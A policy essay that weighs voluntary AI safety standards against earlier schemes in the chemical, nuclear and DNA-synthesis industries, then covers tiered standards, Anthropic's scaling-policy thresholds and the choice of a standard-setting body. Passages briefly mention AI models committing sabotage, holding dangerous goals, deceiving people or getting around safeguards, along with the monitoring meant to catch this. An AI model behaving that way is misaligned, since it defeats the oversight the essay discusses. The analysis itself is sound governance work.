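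The scheme reduced accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A code that shares good practice is useful to a company that already wants the result, but it does much less when the company would have to pay for somebody else's benefit. This suggests that a voluntary AI standard will work better against failures that embarrass or damage the developer than against harms to strangers.

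King and Lenox thought the scheme lacked checking by "informed outsiders". By 2002 the industry was telling critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification.

This let researchers compare the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change among non-members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) did so for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no statistically significant average effect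 on accidents.

These results give little reason to expect that an audit requirement will make up for a weak standard. An auditor can only check what the standard requires. If it requires a company to have a waste-reduction programme but sets no target for how much waste to remove, a plant that still produces a lot of waste will pass as long as its paperwork is good.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, launched by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1996, is the environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A certified facility has to review its environmental practices, write an action plan, assign responsibility, have a way of correcting problems and pass an audit every year. It doesn't have to reach any particular level of emissions or show that it obeys the law. ISO strongly encourages facilities to use outside auditors, but they may audit themselves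 and declare that they comply. Setting up the system and having a third party audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

On paper, it looks much like the certified version of Responsible Care, but the evidence for it is better. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 during which regulators listed each facility as breaking air pollution rules.

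The study accounted for selection in two steps. It first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its size, its past violations, how often inspectors visited and other traits. It then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, using the first step to correct for unrecorded factors that might influence both certification and compliance. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. Those that always complied and those that never did were about equally unlikely to join, perhaps because the first group had little to gain and the second faced too much work.

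Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. This estimate warrants some caution because certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of only about one point. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical correction, which implies that the certified facilities would otherwise have been out of compliance nearly a fifth of the time.

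For this correction, Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's emissions affect whether it breaks the rules only by affecting whether it joins. They argue that air pollution law mostly prescribes equipment and record-keeping, not quantities. This is plausible but not certain, since a badly run plant may both emit more and keep worse records. They report that their results don't depend on this assumption, because the model can instead use assumptions about the shape of the statistical distribution, but those are no easier to verify. They also had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, which may explain part of the effect.

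*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. This makes it less likely that their better compliance reflected only better paperwork.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits discouraged ISO 14001 members from shirking and that the certificate's good reputation made the expense worthwhile. All nine state and federal regulators they interviewed recognised it as an important programme, and one called it the "gold standard" of its type. But they measured compliance with existing law at facilities that inspectors already visited, and they say explicitly that they don't claim ISO 14001 would work if mandatory rules were weaker.

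### Nuclear operators and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators of other American plants realised that one more accident could close them all. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a speech in which one chief executive told his colleagues, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves, and all of them soon joined.

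*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the standard account of how safety changed in the US nuclear power industry after the Three Mile Island accident. It draws on well over one hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, as a main force behind it. He considers this a surprising success for self-regulation.

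INPO sends teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators to inspect each plant. The teams' findings are blunt and confidential. Top executives from every plant then meet to discuss the evaluations, so a chief executive whose plant has done badly has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes this process as more important to INPO's success than fines or public embarrassment.

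Operators can also face financial and regulatory consequences. In a presentation on why INPO works, James Ellis of INPO listed numerical grades and insurance rates among the things that hold operators to account. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, operators have little choice about joining. According to King and Lenox, INPO has also twice given its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

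The operators also share financial liability under the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every licensee in the country has to contribute. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the auditing office of Congress, put the limit on this contribution at $95.8 million for each plant a licensee owns. Each operator therefore has a direct interest in how carefully the others work. This puts nuclear power closer than the chemical industry was to the airline model, in which a company bears the loss it risks.

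The usual evidence that INPO worked is the rise in nuclear plants' capacity factor, which is the electricity they produce as a share of what they could produce at full power all year. It was about 60% the year after the Three Mile Island accident and above 90% by the late 2000s. Taylor and Wolak add that the United States had no major nuclear accident in the three decades after Three Mile Island. Neither fact isolates INPO's effect. The capacity factor measures reliability, which is related to safety but not the same thing, and it had already started to rise in the 1970s. Serious accidents are so rare that their absence from one country is weak evidence that INPO prevented any.

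INPO is the scheme that admirers of voluntary standards cite most, but its effect is the hardest to measure. Every US nuclear operator joined, which avoids the problem of selection but leaves no non-members for comparison. The Three Mile Island accident had also badly frightened operators and led federal regulators to tighten their own rules, both of which could also have made plants safer. Rees's interviews can show how INPO changed the way people worked, which a regression can't, but they can't show how safe the plants would have become without it.

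### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The closest parallel to frontier AI is the screening of DNA orders, which some manufacturers do and others don't. Laboratories routinely send a DNA sequence to a company that manufactures it for them. Most orders are harmless, but a few sequences could help somebody build a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2009 several large manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a legitimate user. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

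Coverage of 80% is high for a voluntary standard. But malicious buyers can take their orders to the other 20%, so the least careful supplier matters most, as with the misuse of AI models. Screening also costs money and delays some orders, so companies that don't screen have a small advantage in price and speed.

Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that it had ordered lightly disguised pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 providers, and that 36 of them shipped the material. Since nearly all the providers failed, those that follow the protocol are unlikely to have done much better than those that don't. However, the orders were designed to evade screening, which may still stop careless or unskilled buyers.

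Nobody seems to have separated the consortium's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, as economists did for the chemical industry. The founders were large companies with reputations to protect, and they would probably have screened orders in some form without a consortium. There is also no public record of refused orders, from members or anyone else, comparable to the chemical industry's emissions reports.

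Governments have been moving towards compulsion, slowly:

- **United States.** A 2024 federal framework told recipients of government research money to buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new text. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would require screening by law.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, which providers and customers may follow or ignore.
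- **European Union.** The Commission's proposed Biotech Act, of December 2025, would make screening a legal duty. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

In early 2026, none of the three had a law in force requiring every provider to screen. The American and European proposals were still pending, so this may have changed later in the year. After some seventeen years, the protocol had given legislators a model to copy, but it had not by itself led every provider to screen.

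### Conditions that go with success

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective schemes. The four cases are broadly consistent with his view, but they are too few and differ in too many ways to show which feature makes a scheme effective.

| Scheme | Who checks | Cost of failing | Shared liability | Regulator in the background | Result |
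|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None, only a shared reputation | General pollution and safety law | Pollution no better, possibly worse; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifier | Loss of certification | None | The same | No detectable further gain |
| ISO 14001 | Usually an outside auditor, every year | Loss of the certificate | None | Clean-air inspectors | Better compliance, probably lower emissions |
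| INPO | Inspectors and peers from other plants | Peer pressure, insurance costs, referral to the regulator | Yes, by law | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large improvement, no comparison group |
| DNA synthesis protocol | Mostly the company itself | Little | None | Weak or still being built | Effect unmeasured, poor results when tested |

The White House Accord gives AI the beginnings of an outside audit, but it lacks test criteria. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that this lack matters as much as whether an audit takes place. INPO's inspectors can recognize a well-run reactor because they have operated one, but an AI auditor who can only confirm that a company has "internal controls" is in the same position as Responsible Care's certifiers in the chemical industry.

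The AI texts don't include expulsion, which would be difficult to use. King and Lenox note that antitrust law restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. A group of six companies would also lose a sixth of its membership by expelling one, so its members may doubt that it would ever expel anyone. The expelled company would lose little unless customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. INPO has less need to expel anyone because its grades already affect what an operator pays for insurance.

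No law makes frontier developers pay for one another's accidents. They share a reputation, as the chemical companies did, but Taylor and Wolak's comparison of nuclear power with banking gives reason not to rely on that. The public can do without nuclear power because there are other ways to make electricity, so the threat to close every plant is believable. Governments regard banks as essential, and the political backlash after the 2008 crisis had only limited effects on the industry as a whole. AI companies could become like banks in this respect if enough of the economy depends on them.

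Europe and California have regulators to enforce their AI laws, which apply whether or not a company has signed up to a voluntary standard. No American federal agency has powers over AI like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear power.

Nuclear operators also had only a limited amount to gain from cutting corners, because regulators set the revenues that plant owners could earn. King and Lenox report that Rees thought it important that regulation had reduced competition between the operators. They could show each other their worst failings without losing customers. Frontier developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff, and the reward for getting ahead may be enormous.

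### Does the comparison with AI hold?

AI may move too fast for these precedents to apply. A pressurised-water reactor works much the same way for decades, so inspectors can build up experience with it, whereas a list of dangerous model capabilities may be out of date in months. Responsible Care took about sixteen years to make outside certification compulsory. The number of actors may also differ. INPO needed to recruit a fixed set of companies in one country, each with a federal licence and a plant that couldn't be hidden. New AI developers can appear quickly, some of them abroad, and anybody can run an open-weight model.

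The objection about numbers is weaker than it sounds for the most capable models. King and Lenox give INPO's small membership as one reason it did better than Responsible Care, and there are fewer frontier developers than either scheme had members. The objection is much stronger where the danger comes from models that many people can copy, and there DNA synthesis is a better comparison than nuclear power.

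Chemical companies shirked for reasons unrelated to how fast chemistry was changing. Joining the scheme improved their image, nobody outside could see what they did, and those that did too little faced no consequences. Faster change makes all of this worse, because outsiders have less time to learn what good practice looks like. So the failures probably apply to AI more than the successes do. But we can't use figures for American chemical plants in the 1990s to estimate how much a safety framework lowers the risk from a model in 2026.

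A fast pace also makes it harder to tell whether a standard works. To evaluate Responsible Care, King and Lenox needed ten years of emissions data, which the law required both members and non-members to report. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record. Unless developers inside and outside a standard start reporting the same incidents in the same way, nobody will be able to do a similar study for AI, and a standard that changes nothing could survive for years, as the first version of Responsible Care's pollution code apparently did.

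## Writing the standard in tiers

Responsible Care gave every member the same codes, however dangerous its chemicals were. A standard can instead have tiers, with stricter requirements at each level. A drafter may want tiers to demand more care for more dangerous work, or to let willing companies promise more than the rest. These aims need different wording, because a company can be free to choose its own tier when the tiers reflect ambition, but not when they reflect danger.

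### Danger tiers and ambition tiers

In a scheme graded by danger, the work determines the tier. A laboratory that starts growing a deadlier virus has to move to a higher tier, whether or not it wants the expense. Most AI safety frameworks follow this pattern, requiring stricter safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

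In a scheme graded by ambition, every adopter meets a minimum standard and can choose a higher tier. LEED, an American certificate for environmentally friendly buildings, has Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum levels. A Silver building differs from a Gold one in how much its owner did, not in the kind of hazard it poses.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels for protecting a model's weights, graded by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and about $1,000, and SL3 a criminal gang or a company insider. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 their top-priority operations, for which RAND imagined up to 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The levels don't settle which models need which protection, so a standard that cites them still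 has to name the capability threshold at which, say, SL4 becomes necessary.

Ambition tiers are rarer in AI, but something similar is emerging. Amodei in effect described a leaders' tier on 30 November 2026, when he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. His own company, Anthropic, falls below that tier because it will wait only 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

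The argument for a leaders' tier is that leading companies prompt others to adopt better practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when a responsible practice drew new recruits to Anthropic, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Those companies then became "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and he concedes that a company has the most influence of this kind when it is in the lead, where it also speeds up the whole field.

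### The biosafety levels, step by step

Biosafety levels are probably the best-known danger tiers. American laboratories take them from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, an advisory manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In outline, a laboratory goes through these steps:

1. The scientist in charge looks up the organism's risk group. Group 1 organisms don't make healthy adults ill, while group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat.
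2. The scientist considers the procedure, which can raise or lower the level. Laboratories could run routine tests for the Covid-19 virus at level 2, for example, but needed level 3 to grow it.
3. A biosafety committee reviews the assessment. For genetic engineering at institutions that receive NIH money for it, the committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.
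4. The laboratory applies the requirements of that level, which build on those of the levels below.

| Level | Typical organism | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic good practice, a sink for washing hands |
| 2 | Hepatitis B virus | Restricted access, ventilated safety cabinets for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Safety cabinets for all open work, air that flows inwards, two sets of self-closing doors |
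| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, a shower on the way out |

Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they start, and an inspector can see whether a room has the right doors. AI developers, by contrast, learn much of what a model can do only after training it, and no inspector can see at a glance whether a model is hard to misuse. The committee also matters, because with it the person who wants to run the experiment doesn't make the final judgment of its danger.

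### Strictness and participation

Stricter requirements reduce risk more at each company that adopts them, but fewer companies do. Treaties pose the same problem. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom define an agreement's depth as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that many treaties are easy to keep because they are shallow, in response to scholars who saw countries keeping most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Deeper agreements need stronger punishments because they make cheating more tempting.

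A voluntary AI standard may therefore achieve very little even if every signatory keeps it. That doesn't mean drafters should always choose the stricter standard. Suppose, as before, that five developers each have an independent annual accident risk of 2%. A strict standard would cut an adopter's risk to 0.5%, but only two developers would adopt it. A modest one would cut the risk to 1.4%, and all five would adopt it.

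| Standard | Chance of no accident | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98⁵ = 0.904 | 9.6% |
| Strict only, two adopt | 0.995² × 0.98³ = 0.932 | 6.8% |
| Modest only, all five adopt | 0.986⁵ = 0.932 | 6.8% |
| Both tiers, two leaders and three on the floor | 0.995² × 0.986³ = 0.949 | 5.1% |
| Both tiers, but one leader drops to the floor | 0.995 × 0.986⁴ = 0.940 | 6.0% |

The strict and modest standards reduce total risk by about the same amount because, when individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum. Two developers that each remove 1.5 percentage points achieve about as much as five that each remove 0.6. One adopter more or fewer would break the tie. A third adopter of the strict standard would lower the total risk to 5.4%, while having only four adopters of the modest standard would leave it at 7.4%.

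Offering both tiers is better than offering either alone, as long as the leaders stay in the upper one. If both leaders drop to the floor, the total goes back to 6.8%. They may well be tempted to, because the floor costs less and still lets them call themselves adopters. Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon modelled a related problem in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), where an environmental group and an industry each offer a label for green products. The two labels together can do the environment less good than the group's label alone, even when both are accurate.

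Tiers can also encourage adopters to do more. Daniel Matisoff and colleagues found in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (2014) that LEED buildings cluster at scores just high enough for a given tier, which suggests that some owners do extra work to reach it. A standard-setting body can strengthen this incentive by making the tiers easy to tell apart, so that a company in the lowest tier can't pass for one in the top tier.

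The right balance between tiers also depends on how the risks combine. For deliberate misuse, the weakest safeguards matter most, so a strict tier that only two careful companies adopt does little, and the drafter should put most of the effort into the minimum tier. For safety research that everyone can copy, a few ambitious adopters may be enough.

A body that can't launch both tiers at once may do better to start with the strict one. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that a small group of committed countries that sets demanding terms and admits others later can achieve deeper cooperation than a group that includes everyone from the start. Reluctant countries would weaken the terms if they helped write them. But this approach works best when outsiders want to join, as countries often do with a trade bloc. An AI developer that stays outside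 a voluntary standard gives up little, so the strict group might stay small.

### The table in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's framework combines danger tiers with something close to ambition tiers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It was apparently still current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August risk report.

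The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table with three columns. The first gives a capability threshold. The second gives what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the third what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the third column on its own, although separate terms cover what it will do if competitors are equally careful. In shortened form, the table looks like this:

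| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve current protections, such as classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
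| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, with security roughly at SL4 |
| AI that people rely on for high-stakes work could plausibly commit sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies and on how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
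| AI fully automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security research, logging of critical work, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument about outsiders, insiders and the models themselves, with security roughly at SL4 |

The automated research row is the most demanding, because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three conditions must hold:

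- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to, say, more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

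Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, or 9 times the "effective" scale. Because gains in AI multiply, two such years in one would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans to become better at breaking its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met a version of the second goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This goal is unusually easy to check because it sets a definite benchmark, although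 Anthropic made the comparison itself.

The industry column is stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models themselves have dangerous goals. Anthropic expects this to require security of about SL4, and it doesn't promise to reach that level unilaterally.

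Anthropic's staff write the risk assessment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside experts review some of the reports and may publish their criticism, but they have no vote, whereas outsiders can be voting members of a biosafety committee.

### From fixed levels to a strong argument

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, was more like the biosafety manual because it defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with specific lists of required controls. Anthropic loosened these requirements in stages. In October 2024, it replaced tests chosen in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was well short of a threshold. Version 3.0, in February 2026, stopped listing controls for future levels and recommended a strong argument for safety instead. It also dropped an implied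 promise to pause if safeguards fell short.

Anthropic explains that its best tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". A list from 2023 might require a defence that no longer matters and leave out one that does. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another of the company's reasons. Crossing a threshold brought such burdensome obligations that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit crossing one.

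This flexibility now makes it much harder to say whether the company has complied. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. That lapse was trivial but unmistakable. There is no equally clear test for whether an argument is strong enough. Failures are still easy to identify where the policy names particular controls. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

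Experts can also disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this argument. Under the policy, Anthropic's executives decide whose judgement prevails. The company acknowledges the difficulty and says that third parties should ideally judge such arguments for all frontier developers.

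A tier can require a strong argument and also list a few minimum controls that anyone with access can confirm, as Anthropic's plan for non-novel weapons does with its classifiers. These controls will go out of date, but updating them is easier than fixing a requirement that nobody can apply.

### How tiers fail

A tier is too vague if nobody can describe what a breach of it would look like. Anthropic reserved its ASL-4 standards for models more dangerous than those it then had, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined those standards. The current threshold for sabotage still depends on terms such as "moderate capacity" and "plausible". A drafter could test a standard by asking several people who didn't write it to sort the same few models into tiers. If they sort the models differently, the standard isn't ready to publish.

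Even when a threshold is precise, it can also be impossible to settle whether a company has crossed it. The rule on doubled progress had this problem in the autumn of 2026. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which puts the threshold of 2 well inside it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in a comment that appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called a crossing by mid-July plausible, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against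 it. More precise measurements would help only up to a point, because the rule also depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements arrive late, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

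Companies may also redefine a tier as their models get close to it. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research several times before declaring that it had met it:

- **March 2025:** There were two thresholds, a lower one for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration.
- **10 February 2026:** Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to establish and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.
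- **24 February 2026:** Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic clarified that "double" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.
- **July 2026:** It excluded the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons.

It looks bad that Anthropic dropped the lower threshold two weeks after a close call. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and Williams and Freund note that the company no longer promises one. But Anthropic published its changes, lowered none of the safeguards already in place, and eventually declared the remaining threshold met. That declaration is only modest evidence of good faith, since a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks.

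Changes to what a tier requires deserve the same scrutiny. On 14 May 2025, eight days before first putting its ASL-3 security standard into effect, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. A standard can make such changes less tempting by applying them only to models whose training starts afterwards. It can also require companies to report, for about a year, how their models would rate under the old wording.

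Some requirements make little sense for companies that publish their model weights. Protecting those weights from theft is pointless, and requiring classifiers does little when users can run the model without them. An open-weight developer would have to stop releasing weights to follow such rules in any meaningful way, so it will probably stay out of the standard. For the most dangerous models, a drafter may want developers to choose between withholding the weights and staying out. In lower tiers, it makes more sense to give open-weight developers requirements that apply before release, such as testing what a model can do with its safeguards removed.

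Company size can cause a similar mismatch. Logging and analysing all critical development work is realistic for Anthropic but may be too much for a firm with thirty employees. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The safest way to do this is to define the tier by what the model can do, so that a small company falls below the threshold only if its model is too weak to be dangerous.

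## Choosing a body to write and maintain the standard

Anthropic's executives decide whether the company's models have reached the tiers in its own policy. Competitors who want to share a standard need somebody else to write it, keep it up to date and settle arguments about what it means. Their choice of body affects how fast the standard can change, how much the people writing it know about frontier models, and whether a company outside the group has any reason to follow it.

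### The candidates

An industry group is usually the quickest option. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Forum's members include every major frontier developer except xAI, though this count leaves out Chinese companies. The members' staff know the technology better than almost anyone and can change a standard as soon as they agree. But the Forum has no legal authority, no company has to join, and no government agency oversees it.

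A government institute doesn't depend on the companies for money. The obvious American candidates are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Neither can punish a company for ignoring its advice, and both are vulnerable to political interference. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

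Formal consensus bodies include ISO, its electrical counterpart IEC, and their European equivalents CEN and CENELEC. They write standards in committees, with rules on who may take part and how to appeal. This process gives the standards credibility but makes them slow to produce. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards supporting the EU's AI Act by April 2025. The committees missed the deadline, and their first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. Most of this work covers high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, so it has little relevance to frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001 is finished, but it sets no limits on a model's capabilities.

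An independent non-profit can be both expert and quick. METR, for example, had the skill to investigate Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks. The weakness of a non-profit is that it depends on companies for access. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies let evaluators in at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A non-profit that annoys a company may therefore lose its access.

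The remaining candidate is a self-regulatory organisation supervised by a government agency. The industry pays for it and helps write its rules, but the agency can veto or change them. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Reach over abstainers | Power to sanction |
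|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry group | Fast while members agree | High | Low | Only by example | Expulsion at most |
| Government institute | Moderate | Good, but staff are hard to keep | From companies, not from politicians | Through guidance and official testing | None of its own |
| Formal consensus body | Slow, often years | Broad, but thin on frontier models | Moderate, with many industry staff on committees | Strong where a law relies on the standard | Loss of a certificate |
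| Independent non-profit | Fast | High in its speciality | High if its funding is | Through publicity | Public criticism |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Faster than an agency | High if it pays well | Mixed | Strong within one country if membership is compulsory | Fines, suspension, expulsion |

No candidate does well on every criterion. The bodies that can start soonest have the least power over organizations that don't adopt the standard, and only a law can give a body that power.

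### From informal practice to formal standard

A standard can pass from one kind of body to another as it matures. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written before the EU adopted its AI Act, O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe the usual American route:

1. Safety experts at different companies compare notes informally and settle on some good practices.
2. A private standard-setting organisation turns some of these into a precise text. Anyone with a stake can take part, no single interest may dominate, and participants can appeal against decisions.
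3. Legislators or regulators write a rule that points to the standard instead of spelling out the technical details. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference.
4. International bodies such as ISO try to reconcile the versions that different countries use.

The EU often reverses the middle of this sequence by passing a law in general terms and then asking bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to write the detailed standards. This is how the AI Act came to depend on standards that did not yet exist.

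The American approach spares lawmakers from making technical judgements they aren't equipped to make, and a standard-setting organisation can usually revise a standard faster than a government can revise a regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues also list serious drawbacks. Industry employees fill many of the committee seats, the public has little say, and everyone has to do things the same way even when experimenting would be better. A copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars.

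They therefore suggest looking into a new organisation devoted to the safety of very advanced AI. It would provide its standards for free, revise them very quickly and keep the cost of following them low. It would also state how much risk each standard removes when a company applies it properly. This last idea deserves more attention than it gets, because it would make the drafters produce and publish the kind of estimate shown in the five-developer example.

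Peter Cihon, who had earlier called for work on AI standards, replied that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard". They mostly spread practices from the leading companies to everyone else. This limits what any of these bodies can do for frontier AI, where the leading companies create much of the danger and may not have found a practice good enough to copy. This limit matters less for preventing deliberate misuse, where the main task is to improve the weakest safeguards.

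### Hassabis's proposal

The main American proposal of 2026 was meant to create a body that could act quickly and had legal force. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published it on 14 July. In the weeks before, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

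His plan, which Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets out in a few paragraphs, would work like this:

- **Who it covers.** The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model above the threshold is "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open. Everything below is exempt, which protects most start-ups and universities.
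- **Testing.** Developers voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or get around their safeguards.
- **Revision.** The body updates its tests perhaps every three months. At first it consults the developers about them, but later it writes tests that they haven't seen, so that nobody can train a model to pass.
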